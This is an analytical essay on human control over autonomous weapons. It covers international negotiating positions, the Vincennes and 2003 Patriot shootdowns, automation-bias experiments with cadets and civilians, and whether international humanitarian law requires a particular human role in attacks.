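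Human Rights Watch objected for the opposite reason. It feared that states would use context to justify dangerous weapons. Its speaker recalled that defenders of cluster munitions had said they would be safe to use against tanks in a desert. Once states had these weapons, they used them repeatedly in cities and towns. Human Rights Watch therefore wanted the level of human control to determine whether a context is appropriate, rather than the reverse.

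The history of cluster munitions is good evidence that citing a safe setting, such as a desert, does not stop an army that has the weapon from using it elsewhere. It is weaker evidence against a binding rule on where forces may use the weapon, because its defenders offered the desert only as an example and were not legally limited to it. The failure of fences and signs around minefields is more worrying for those who rely on the context of use, because armies did take those measures and civilians were still at risk.

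When circumstances change, it matters whether the context determines the level of control or the available control determines the context in which a weapon may be used. The order would make no difference if states had a complete list of which levels of control were acceptable in which places, but they have no such list. Suppose the enemy jams the link to a munition over a town. An army that adjusts control to the context might argue that supervision is no longer feasible and that less control is therefore appropriate. If the available control determines the context, the munition has to leave the town or end its mission.

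This example shows that the word "context" is ambiguous. An empty sea reduces the need for supervision because there is little for the weapon to hit by mistake. Jamming and high tempo make supervision less feasible, while the danger to civilians stays the same or grows. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish these cases and expect users to compensate with tighter limits when supervision isn't feasible. The phrase "context-appropriate" doesn't distinguish them, so a state could use it in either sense.

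### A fixed minimum with variable additions

One possible compromise is to require a minimum set of measures in all circumstances and add others depending on the circumstances. Boulanin and colleagues noted this possibility in 2020, with reference to the GGE's discussions. Article 36 (2025) found a two-tier structure in the rolling text's rules on control. Ireland's proposal to prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest is similar.

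Proposals for the minimum vary. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, renewed the call for a ban on antipersonnel systems. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asks states to restore a deleted requirement that a weapon's effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to its users.

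A minimum based on the type of target is relatively easy to apply, because an outsider can often tell whether a weapon's target profile represents a person or a tank, at least with access to the software. It would also put some armies at a serious disadvantage, because many armed groups drive ordinary pickup trucks, which are military objectives only because of how the groups use them. It would not protect a family living beside a military radar, so the rules on place and time would still have to provide much of the protection.

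Fixed limits on area and time are less suitable because they don't measure the danger. Suppose a treaty capped every search at 10 square kilometres and half an hour. In a town where similar civilian vehicles appear at 50 per square kilometre per hour, with the same invented error rate of 1%, a mission at the cap would have an expected 2.5 wrong attacks and about a 92% chance of at least one. In a desert with 0.005 such vehicles per square kilometre per hour, a six-hour search of 100 square kilometres would have about a 3% chance of at least one wrong attack, but the treaty would prohibit it. A cap is still simple to check, and it forces someone to decide again before the search continues.

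A minimum with additions therefore addresses the concerns of the supporters of context quite well, because a ship's gun and a radar-hunting munition can meet the same minimum and then face different limits. It addresses the critics' concerns only in part, because states would still set the additions themselves, and a state that chose very few could say that the minimum was enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme instead makes strict control the default and allows internationally agreed exceptions. The two approaches differ most in unforeseen situations, where their scheme would require the strictest control and a minimum with additions might require only the minimum.

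Neither approach would satisfy a state that opposes any new international limits. For other states, a rule about which circumstances justify less supervision could close much of the loophole. Under this rule, a state could reduce supervision where civilians are absent or the target is unmistakable, but not because the communications link is weak or the attack is fast. In the last two cases, it would have to shrink the area, shorten the mission or not use the weapon.

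## How the technology limits what the human can do

An operator can change the outcome of an attack only if they have information about the target and its surroundings, an understanding of what the weapon is doing and why, time to decide, and a working means to act. None of these makes up for the lack of another. For example, a pilot who sees a child run up to the target cannot intervene if the link to the drone has been lost.

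According to Puscas, an interface has to let operators observe a system's status, predict its behaviour and influence it. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) say operators must understand how the system picks targets, including its known weaknesses, and the situation around it. Operators must also be able to question the system's choices and abort an attack. Neither source lists time as a separate requirement, although Bode and Watts give speed as one of the main reasons why control becomes meaningless.

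Technology can deprive an operator of information, understanding of the system, time to decide, or the means to act. A radar track shows an object's position and speed but not what it looks like. Software may classify the object for reasons that nobody can interpret. A faster missile leaves less time to decide, and a munition with no recall function gives the operator no way to call off the attack after launch.

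### A time budget for missile defence

Suppose a ship's radar detects an incoming missile 15 kilometres away. The missile will reach the ship in 50 seconds if it travels at 300 metres per second, or in 15 seconds at 1,000 metres per second. The crew has less time than that to decide, because the defence system needs some of it.

The other figures in this example are invented. The crew has to destroy the missile at least 3 kilometres away, with an interceptor that flies at 600 metres per second. The system needs 8 seconds to track and classify the missile and 2 seconds to launch.

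| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detection to impact | 50 s | 15 s |
| Missile's last 3 km | −10 s | −3 s |
| Interceptor's flight to 3 km | −5 s | −5 s |
| Tracking and classification | −8 s | −8 s |
| Launch | −2 s | −2 s |
| **Left for a human decision** | **25 s** | **−3 s** |

An officer has 25 seconds against the slower missile. That is enough time to look at the track, check whether the object answers a friend-or-foe signal and ask a colleague one question, but probably not to consult another ship.

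Against the faster missile, a person has no time to decide whether to fire. Even if the software fired without waiting for anyone, the interceptor would meet the missile less than 2 kilometres from the ship. A person can decide whether to put the system in automatic mode only before the missile appears.

Earlier detection would give the officer the most extra time to decide. Detection at 30 kilometres would leave 75 seconds for the slower missile and 12 for the faster one. Faster software would add less time. If tracking and classification took 3 seconds instead of 8, the officer would have 2 seconds to decide about the faster missile, and could press a button in that time but hardly consider whether there was a reason not to.

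More time does not guarantee a good decision. The captain of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, decided to fire four minutes after the aircraft appeared on the radar.

### What operators learn from a screen

The Vincennes' crew believed the airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system showed it climbing. Bode and Watts trace the mistake to the way Aegis presented its tracks. The system had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change, and anyone who looked up the old number would have found an aircraft that was descending. A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had the same radar data but no Aegis. The frigate's captain held fire because the airliner had not behaved like a combat aircraft.

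Writers on automation draw opposite lessons from this case. Puscas blames excessive trust in Aegis as well as a poor display. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which reports an experiment with American officer cadets, uses the case as an example of too little trust. According to the paper, Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. But Bode and Watts report that the Pentagon's investigation found Aegis could not determine aircraft types and left that to human judgement. The problem therefore seems to have been mainly that the crew misread the system, rather than that they trusted it too much or too little.

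Puscas divides an operator's awareness of a situation into three levels. An air-defence officer, for example, has to perceive that four aircraft are present, comprehend that they threaten a particular base, and project where they will be in a minute. A list of positions and speeds helps with perception, but the officer still has to work out what the aircraft are there to do.

A good interface may give the operator less control over the machine. In studies of reconnaissance drones, operators wanted to "fly the camera", so designers concentrated on interfaces that freed them from controlling the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. The operators could then focus on what they were looking at. But many specialists think that a simple display hides a system's complexity from the user without reducing it. If designers simplify the screen by leaving out signs that a classification is doubtful, the operator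 is less likely to notice a mistake.

Designers can also try to keep operators alert. A British defence ministry paper that Puscas cites suggests having them search for defined objects or explore anomalies, and other designs prompt them to check the system's status. One expert she interviewed doubted how much this could help. The expert said that long quiet periods in command centres end suddenly, and that it is then hard to make sense of what is happening, however good the interface.

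### What machine learning adds

Engineers write the criteria for a target in older air-defence systems, whereas machine-learning software derives them from examples. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes that armed forces already use loitering munitions that use AI, generally computer vision, to help recognise targets.

Engineers can read a rule such as "fast, descending and not answering the friend-or-foe signal" and judge whether it is too broad, but a trained neural network contains no such rule. It turns an image into a score through a very large number of calculations, and even its developers may not be able to say which features of the image affected the score.

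Explanation tools can help to some extent. One popular method, LIME, makes small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and lists the features that contributed most to the result. Puscas reports that LIME is sometimes unreliable and that mostly only machine-learning experts can understand such tools. Explanations also give operators more to read in combat, and a persuasive one can increase an operator's trust when they should be checking further.

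A probability on the screen has similar problems. In Puscas's example, a display rates an object 87% likely to be a legitimate target, but the operator does not learn whether 87% is enough to attack or what the remaining 13% might be.

How often a system's alarms are right depends partly on where the army uses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system recognises 95% of military lorries and mistakes 5% of civilian ones for military. On a road where half of 2,000 lorries are military, it raises 950 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 95% of the alarms are right. On a road where only 100 of the 2,000 are military, it raises 95 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so half of the alarms are wrong, although every alarm looks the same to the operator.

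This calculation assumes that the error rates stay constant, but they may change on unfamiliar data. Software trained on pictures of clean lorries in summer may do much worse with muddy lorries in snow, or may rely on the background, as the program that recognised wolves by the snow did. The software may still give a high score to an object unlike anything in its training data.

Finally, the software may change after testing. If it continues to learn in the field, it will learn differently there than on the training ground, so instructors have no stable behaviour to teach, and operators have an outdated idea of where the system is likely to fail. An army can avoid this by freezing the software, but it must then test a new version and retrain its crews whenever the enemy changes its camouflage.

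### Two Patriot shootings in 2003

Human-machine interaction can go wrong even without machine learning. In the first weeks of the Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several contributory factors:

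- The software's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not the ones that Iraq was known to have. They were so broad that a descending aircraft could meet them.
- The Tornado did not answer the battery's encrypted friend-or-foe signal, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used.
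- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a limited picture of the airspace.
- The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The ministry says the crew had about a minute to decide, whereas Puscas says operators have only 10 seconds to veto the computer's solution. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and fired in perceived self-defence. The crew therefore had the authority to hold fire, and possibly the time, but lacked the information that would have given them a reason to do so.

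Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby while the batteries stayed in automatic mode, so that a person would take a second look before a missile was fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this arrangement failed. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The officer did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent missile.

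*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Washington Post, 2004) reports a different account, from a Central Command summary. In it, operators at two batteries and the command post each mistook the aircraft for a missile. Their reports seemed to confirm one another, which made all of them more confident, and the command post ordered the launch. The two accounts differ on whether anyone intended to fire. Hawley attributes the failure of the extra step to an officer who misunderstood the system's mode. In Central Command's account, several people checked the threat, but they all made the same mistake, and their agreement made it harder to notice.

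Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the war, two of which hit friendly aircraft. Two days after the loss of the Tornado, a battery also locked on to an American F-16 but did not shoot it down. SpaceNews reports that the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, nevertheless judged the system's performance against missiles a "substantial success". These findings are compatible because the same readiness to fire quickly helps against missiles and endangers aircraft.

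### Why people supervise machines badly

Hawley traces the Patriot accidents to a decision in the 1970s to base the system's automatic mode on the logic of Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There was little else at that altitude to mistake for a target, and Safeguard's users would have accepted a high risk of error in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

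In 2004, Major General Michael Vane asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people cannot watch a reliable machine attentively for hours, and that when it fails they are slow to notice and understand what is happening. Reliability makes this worse, because operators of a system that has worked for months have little practice with its failures and little reason to expect any. Better automation can therefore reduce the number of mistakes while making each one harder for a person to catch.

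Bode and Watts found the same change across a much larger group of weapons, 28 air-defence systems. They catalogued the systems' automated and autonomous features and examined the human role in accidents with four of them, including the shooting down of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. As armed forces handed more tasks to machines, operators went from active control to passive supervision. Operators now have less to do, but the remaining work is very hard because they must judge within seconds whether a complex system is wrong. Bode and Watts argue that decades of this practice have led states to accept a smaller human role as normal, though none has said so in Geneva.

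The catalogue is good evidence of how widely armed forces have automated air defence. The accidents are weaker evidence of how often supervision fails, because Bode and Watts selected cases in which it had failed. There is also usually no public report when an operator correctly stops an engagement.

### An experiment in nine countries

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in a 2022 survey, before chatbots became common. The survey covered roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

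Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each completed ten rounds with partly or fully hidden features and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, they then received advice, which came at random from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could keep or change their answer. The advice was right or wrong, and was either extensively tested or "still undergoing testing". Control rounds had no advice.

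The probability of switching after advice from the algorithm was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more careful. People also switched more often in harder rounds.

The curve measures reliance on the algorithm's advice, which is sometimes the right choice, as when someone switches from a wrong answer to a right one. The participants also had good reason to accept help, because they averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than a coin toss. The experiment supports the idea that knowledge of AI affects how people use it, but the differences are modest and it provides little evidence about trained operators.

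Its result on knowledge also doesn't mean more accurate machines would solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made significantly more errors of this kind with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. When accuracy varies, operators often catch the machine's mistakes and so keep checking it.

### When a required human step adds no control

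A rule can require a person to approve every attack, but approval adds control only if the person is more likely to reject a wrong recommendation than a right one. Suppose two officers comply with this rule, and a system recommends 1,000 attacks to each, 100 of them wrong. The first officer rejects 5% of the recommendations roughly at random, which stops 5 wrong attacks and 45 right ones, so 10% of the remaining attacks are still wrong. The second has better information and more time, and rejects 80 of the wrong recommendations and 20 of the right ones, so only 20 of the remaining 900 attacks, or about 2%, are wrong.

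The same is true of analysts who approve names on an AI-generated target list. In air defence, the F/A-18 shootdown shows that an extra step can even create a new way to fail, because the officer meant "ready" only as preparation, but it allowed the system to fire.

Regulators could ask for evidence of what human approval achieves. An army could insert false tracks into exercises, at a realistic pace and after hours of routine, and count how many its operators reject. If they reject almost none, the army would have to change the interface, give operators more time, or stop counting their approval as a safeguard. Armed forces may not want to publish the results, because these could help an enemy deceive their crews, but they could use the results in their own weapons reviews.

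A person can be blamed for a step that gives them no added control. After the F/A-18 shooting, an army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at the command post for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unwarranted because the crews had done what the army trained them to do. Central Command took no disciplinary action, according to the Washington Post. Puscas sees a similar danger in perfectly explainable systems, because the operator who had read the explanation could then bear all the responsibility for an error.

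Clauses on interfaces and automation bias, such as those in the GGE's drafts, can improve an operator's information and understanding, but they cannot restore a communications link the enemy has jammed or give the operator more time to decide. When the operator lacks the time or means to act, only tighter limits on area, duration or targets can reduce the danger.

### What training, testing and design can restore

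A defender of human supervision can reply that the 2003 accidents show the need for better preparation, since the crews had poor training, bad criteria and missing equipment, all of which an army can correct. Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the main risks come from how people use military AI and sometimes rely on it too much.

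The best recent evidence for this reply comes from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. In the trials where the algorithm was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, whereas the civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

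Kahn and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the two surveys were three years apart. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians, so they had better reason to trust their own judgment. The adjustment for practice scores partly corrects for this. However, in the same analysis, people's background in AI did not predict how often they followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that teaching cadets about AI made them more careful. Their general military training, or the kind of person who applies to West Point, could explain the result equally well.

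The study also reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, in roughly 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the researchers included every easy round with AI advice, even when it matched the participant's own answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice.

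The task also leaves out much of what went wrong in 2003. In every round, the cadets looked at a picture and made an active choice. They did not have to stay alert through a quiet night or notice that the system had missed something. In the easier rounds they could also check the answer themselves, which a Patriot crew looking at a symbol on a radar display cannot do.

Experience with real systems partly supports the reply. After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy spent seven years on research and changed the Aegis displays to remove obvious sources of error. Bode and Watts also quote Thales, which makes the French Crotale air-defence system, on the value of an infrared camera that lets operators see whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. Thales has an interest in praising its own product, but the Patriot crew did lack a picture of the object. Puscas cites studies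 in which people performed better, and took over from the machine more successfully, when it displayed its level of uncertainty.

The army also changed Patriot training. It accepted that the system is not always right, added incidents like those of 2003 to its exercises, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But 14 years after the shootings, Hawley found that training was not much longer than before and that personnel rotations moved operators on before they became experts. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred when tests of new software departed from the script. Hawley compares Patriot units unfavourably with air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks, where crews stay alert to small signs of trouble. Those organisations show that people can manage dangerous systems reliably, but they had to build a distinct culture to do so, sometimes against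 the habits of the larger service.

The most effective change after the second shooting was a US Air Force order barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the engagement. The units did not launch again in that war. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for such approval, so the order in effect removed Patriot from combat, and that luckily no more missiles came.

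*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examined Tesla's driver assistance, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defence, and concluded that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and procedures. That is plausible for errors caused by poor information or understanding, as long as the operator has time to use what they have learned. For the missile that left the operator three seconds too few to respond, the person who must be trained is whoever decides beforehand to switch on automatic mode. That person needs to know how broad the software's criteria are, which routes friendly aircraft will fly and whether the battery's communications work. Failures in all three areas contributed to the loss of the Tornado.

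## Does existing law require a particular human role?

No rule of international humanitarian law (IHL) refers expressly to autonomous weapons. Lawyers who believe that IHL nevertheless requires a human role derive it from older rules, in four steps:

1. IHL binds states and people, not machines.
2. Its rules on attack require evaluative judgements, above all about proportionality.
3. Those judgements depend on the facts at the time and place of the attack.
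4. People must therefore be able to foresee and limit what a weapon does there.

The main provisions are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, and Article 57 lists the precautions that attackers must take.

### The law binds people

States and armed groups are abstract entities, so they can obey the law only through people. The ICRC concludes that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and must answer for that decision, although machines can carry out technical tasks in the process.

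States agree that a machine cannot be held to account. Guiding principle (b) of 2019 rules out transferring accountability to machines, and the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, covers only natural persons. States disagree about whether a machine may do part of what the law requires. In the SIPRI report *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) found three views among states and experts. Some hold that only people can carry out legal duties. Others care mainly about avoiding unlawful harm, and would in theory let a machine carry out some of the duties. A middle group reserves the duties for people but thinks people may, and perhaps should, rely on machines when this reduces harm.

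The middle view reveals a gap in the argument, because someone who owes a duty need not perform every part of it in person. A taxpayer, for example, may use software to calculate a tax return but is still liable for mistakes. Similarly, people are responsible for an attack because IHL binds them, but this does not establish how much of the attack they must decide themselves.

### Proportionality is a judgement

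Article 51 requires attackers to compare the civilian harm they expect with the "concrete and direct military advantage" they anticipate, but the two have no common unit. Suppose an attack on a radar would probably kill two civilians who live next to it. If the radar guides missiles that threaten a rescue flight tonight, a commander might judge that the harm is not excessive. If the flight has already landed, destroying the same radar may bring hardly any advantage. A munition's sensors can't detect this difference, because it depends on the commander's plans.

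Some states and experts regard automating such judgements as a technical problem. According to the SIPRI report, they think programmers could turn the judgements into conditions that a machine can check. For example, a munition might break off its attack if it detected people within the blast radius. If it applied the conditions accurately and as its user intended, nobody would need to supervise it after launch. In more complex surroundings, a person would have to compensate for the machine's weaknesses, but perhaps only until the technology improved.

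Their opponents reply that no formula can capture what is "excessive", so users must assess proportionality themselves before the attack. This is a convincing objection to a general formula. But a commander can judge in advance that the radar is worth attacking tonight only if nobody is nearby, and leave the munition to check whether anyone is. That judgement remains valid until the plans change. Proportionality therefore requires a human judgement, but not always at the moment of the strike. The ICRC blog post that equates autonomous control with human control reaches a similar conclusion.

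Some attacks also require very little weighing of civilian harm against military advantage. A ship's captain who uses a gun to shoot down missiles over an empty sea expects no civilian harm, so this step of the argument matters most where civilians are present.

### The facts can change after launch

The law judges attackers by what they could expect, not by what happened. According to the automatic United Nations transcript of the GGE's September 2026 session, Singapore made this point and said that the standard does not require perfect prediction. The words "expected" and "anticipated" in Article 51 support this reading.

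Article 57 also imposes duties that continue after the decision to attack. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Norway cited the duty of constant care when it objected to a draft that seemed to treat a judgement made before activation as always sufficient. It accepted that such a judgement is sometimes enough, but argued that people may have to reassess an attack when circumstances change.

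Some states infer from these duties that someone must supervise an autonomous weapon and be able to stop it. Others reply that attackers need to take only feasible precautions, and that a general duty to supervise could outlaw the many existing missiles that nobody can recall after launch. This is a good argument against requiring a permanent link to every weapon. But such a missile usually flies for seconds or minutes towards a target that someone has chosen, while a loitering munition may search for hours and then select a target itself.

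The duty to cancel also depends on what "becomes apparent". If nobody can see the target area after launch, nothing will become apparent. A state might therefore seem able to avoid the duty by choosing a weapon that sends back no information, but Article 57 partly prevents this by also requiring attackers to take feasible precautions when they choose their weapons. A commander who has a munition with a camera and a recall function, but sends one with neither into a town, would need a good reason.

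According to the ICRC, users who judge all the possible strikes at launch must also allow for changes they could reasonably foresee. Suppose a crew wants to release a munition at 7:30 to operate for an hour over a district where a market opens at 8:00. The crew has to consider strikes among the shoppers, even though the market is empty at launch. It would not have to predict that a bus would break down beside a radar on a road closed to traffic.

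### From judgement to control over effects

A commander who can't foresee what a weapon will do can't estimate the harm it will cause. A commander who judges an attack lawful only north of a river also needs some way to keep the weapon north of it.

Article 51 also directly supports this conclusion by prohibiting attacks with weapons whose effects the attackers cannot limit as the law requires. This prohibition would apply even if a machine could assess proportionality.

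Israel objected at the same session that IHL does not require a human determination for each use. It wanted the GGE's text to focus on the lawful outcome rather than the decision process, and described judgement and control as possible ways to comply with the law, not as requirements in themselves. The July 2024 draft, on which Article 36 (2024) commented, had gone further, calling control "needed" for compliance.

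Israel's emphasis on outcomes is hard to reconcile with Article 57, which also regulates the process of attacking. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and skipping a feasible check breaks this duty even if the target turns out to be lawful. The United Kingdom cited the same article as a source of required judgements about expected effects and military advantage, which armed forces put into practice through measures of control. It added that human mechanisms are only part of those measures.

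States also disagree about what it takes to put a judgement into practice. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. If care were enough, a diligent commander would meet the requirement whatever the weapon was capable of, even with no way to keep a munition inside its search area.

Singapore feared that requiring such a capacity throughout an operation would mean constant human control, which is impossible in air defence when threats arrive within seconds. Norway replied that people need the capacity only when the law requires a judgement. For a ship's gun, that might be when the captain switches on automatic mode and again when the ship approaches a harbour.

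### Who must do what, when and where

The SIPRI report came out of a one-year project in which researchers compared states' written positions and talked with experts. They divided the legal question into who must do what, when and where. The table gives the main answers they found.

| | Broadly agreed | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Who | People are responsible for using the weapon | Whether one commander must make the legal judgements or several people can share them; whether a machine may carry out part of them |
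| What | The user must foresee whether the attack could have unlawful effects | Whether software can make evaluative judgements; what sensor data is enough to identify a lawful target |
| When | The less predictable the surroundings, the closer the judgement must be to the use of force | When an attack begins and ends; whether someone must supervise the weapon after launch |
| Where | Limits on the area make the effects more predictable, and users must assess each case | How large the area may be; how much the user must know about it |

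Some states want one commander to make these judgments and take responsibility for them, because that person is best placed to assess the circumstances. Others point out that armed forces already divide these decisions among many people. An intelligence officer might choose the target profile and a lawyer might approve the search area before a commander orders the launch. Critics fear that sharing responsibility this way will leave nobody fully responsible. Defenders think it works as long as the chain of command is clear about who decides what.

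Many of the legal duties apply to attacks, so when they apply depends on what counts as an "attack". One of the CCW's protocols treats placing a mine as using the weapon, and Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac consider activation the closest equivalent for an autonomous weapon. However, the United States argued in 2019 that activating a weapon might not be an attack. If an attack begins at activation, the duty to cancel it applies throughout a munition's six-hour search. If it begins only when the munition picks a target, the crew could argue that this duty did not yet apply during the search, although the broader duty of constant care would still apply.

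It can be just as hard to tell when an attack has ended. If the crew changes the target profile halfway through the search, what follows may count as a new attack or as a continuation of the old one. A new attack would presumably require a new legal assessment.

IHL gives little guidance on how large a search area may be, but one relevant rule prohibits attackers from bombarding a town as if several clearly separate military objectives in it were a single objective. The SIPRI researchers ask whether this rule prevents an army from programming a weapon to attack several distinct targets in one mission without new authorisation, or allows it if the targets belong to one larger, identifiable objective. States had not settled this question.

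The researchers concluded that IHL sets no general requirement for the type and degree of human-machine interaction. Some states and experts believe that the law regulates only the effects of military action, so any combination of people and machines is acceptable if the effects are lawful. Others believe that it also requires people to make certain judgements. Article 57 supports the second reading, because some of its duties concern what attackers do before any harm occurs. Even on that reading, the law does not specify how long before a strike people may make those judgements.

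### The ICRC, Türkiye and Russia

In September 2026 the ICRC told the GGE that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. The ICRC said this was not a new rule, because existing rules already require users to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons.

A person can control a weapon's effects without controlling the weapon itself. A gunner can't steer a shell in flight but can control its effects by choosing the target, the type of shell and the moment to fire. Conversely, an operator may be able to steer and recall a munition but be unable to foresee whom it will harm, because the screen shows only blurred heat spots.

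The ICRC's written position is consistent with its statement. In its August working paper, the ICRC regarded a prohibition on weapons with uncontrollable effects as implementing the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. It described its proposals on weapons that target people and on objects that are military by nature as additional to existing law.

The ICRC's position is weaker on the practical measures in the GGE's text, such as limits on area and duration. It said all of them are required for autonomous weapons, though the details can vary, and that they reflect existing military practice. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. Practice alone would not prove the ICRC right, because a practice becomes customary law only if states follow it out of a sense of legal duty. For example, a navy may limit how long its gun stays in automatic mode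 only to avoid shooting down its own helicopters.

Türkiye does not think the references to control and human judgement set a new standard, and it agrees with the ICRC that the law does not require constant direct control. The two differ mainly over what existing IHL contains. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so Articles 51 and 57 do not bind it as treaty law. Lawyers generally consider the core of these rules to be customary law, which binds all states. But according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye also said that accepting the GGE's wording did not mean accepting that the wording reflects settled custom. It could therefore agree to a sentence about control while denying that it is legally obliged to do what the sentence describes.

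Russia would leave the forms of human control to each state. According to the United Nations transcript from the following week, it also expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm. Consistent with the view that only effects matter, it argued in a 2020 paper quoted by the SIPRI researchers that such weapons avoid mistakes caused by an operator's mental state or moral attitudes.

International law often sets a result and lets states choose the means, so Russia's position is not unreasonable in itself. But a form of control that left a weapon's effects unlimited would break the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Article 57 also requires some specific conduct, such as verifying targets, and a state bound by it cannot substitute a method it prefers. Russia's position is strongest on questions the law leaves open, such as whether to rely on an operator or on a short time limit.

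### Accountability as an argument for both sides

Both sides also argue from accountability. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) holds that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Criminal law partly supports this argument, because a war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful result. When an autonomous weapon hits civilians, poor precautions are a more likely cause than a deliberate attack. The SIPRI researchers found no clear basis in IHL treaties for treating a failure to take precautions as a war crime. Lawyers also disagree on whether recklessness is enough for a conviction. A commander who releases a poorly understood munition might therefore escape punishment, which is one form of the responsibility gap described earlier.

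The opposing argument is that existing law already assigns responsibility without a new standard of control. A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime, and it can also be responsible for its own omissions. The United States, for example, accepts that a state may be responsible for violations that result from inadequate training or supervision. But a state could claim that a failure was an unforeseeable accident, for which it might not be responsible. Some experts therefore propose strict liability, under which the state would be liable without proof of fault.

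Neither argument settles what role people must have in an attack. A responsibility gap would be a good reason to change the law, but it doesn't prove that the law already prohibits the weapons that cause it. A state's duty to pay for unlawful harm doesn't entitle it to use a weapon whose effects nobody can limit.

### Clarification or new law

If existing law requires a particular human role, a new text would only clarify that requirement. The requirement would bind states whether or not they accepted the text, and weapons that did not meet it would already be unlawful. If existing law does not require a particular role, a standard of control would be new law and would normally bind only the states that accepted it. This is why delegations argued over whether "human judgement and control" was a new legal standard.

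The four-step argument supports an answer between these two. People must judge an attack before they launch it, be able to limit its effects, and respond to new information as far as feasible. The law does not specify whether they do this with an operator, a time limit or an exclusion zone. A requirement to control a weapon's effects would therefore clarify existing law. A rule that no munition may search for more than thirty minutes without a new human decision would add a legal obligation, although it would help people meet an existing one.

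Clarifying the law would still have practical value. Austria warned in September that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. This could happen in national weapons reviews. Reviewers who believe that a machine may carry out legal judgements will test whether it does so correctly, while those who believe that only people may do so will test whether the machine helps or hinders its user. The same munition could then pass in one country and fail in another. The ICRC argues that IHL already restricts autonomous weapons but "does not provide all the answers", and wants binding rules partly to give developers more certainty.

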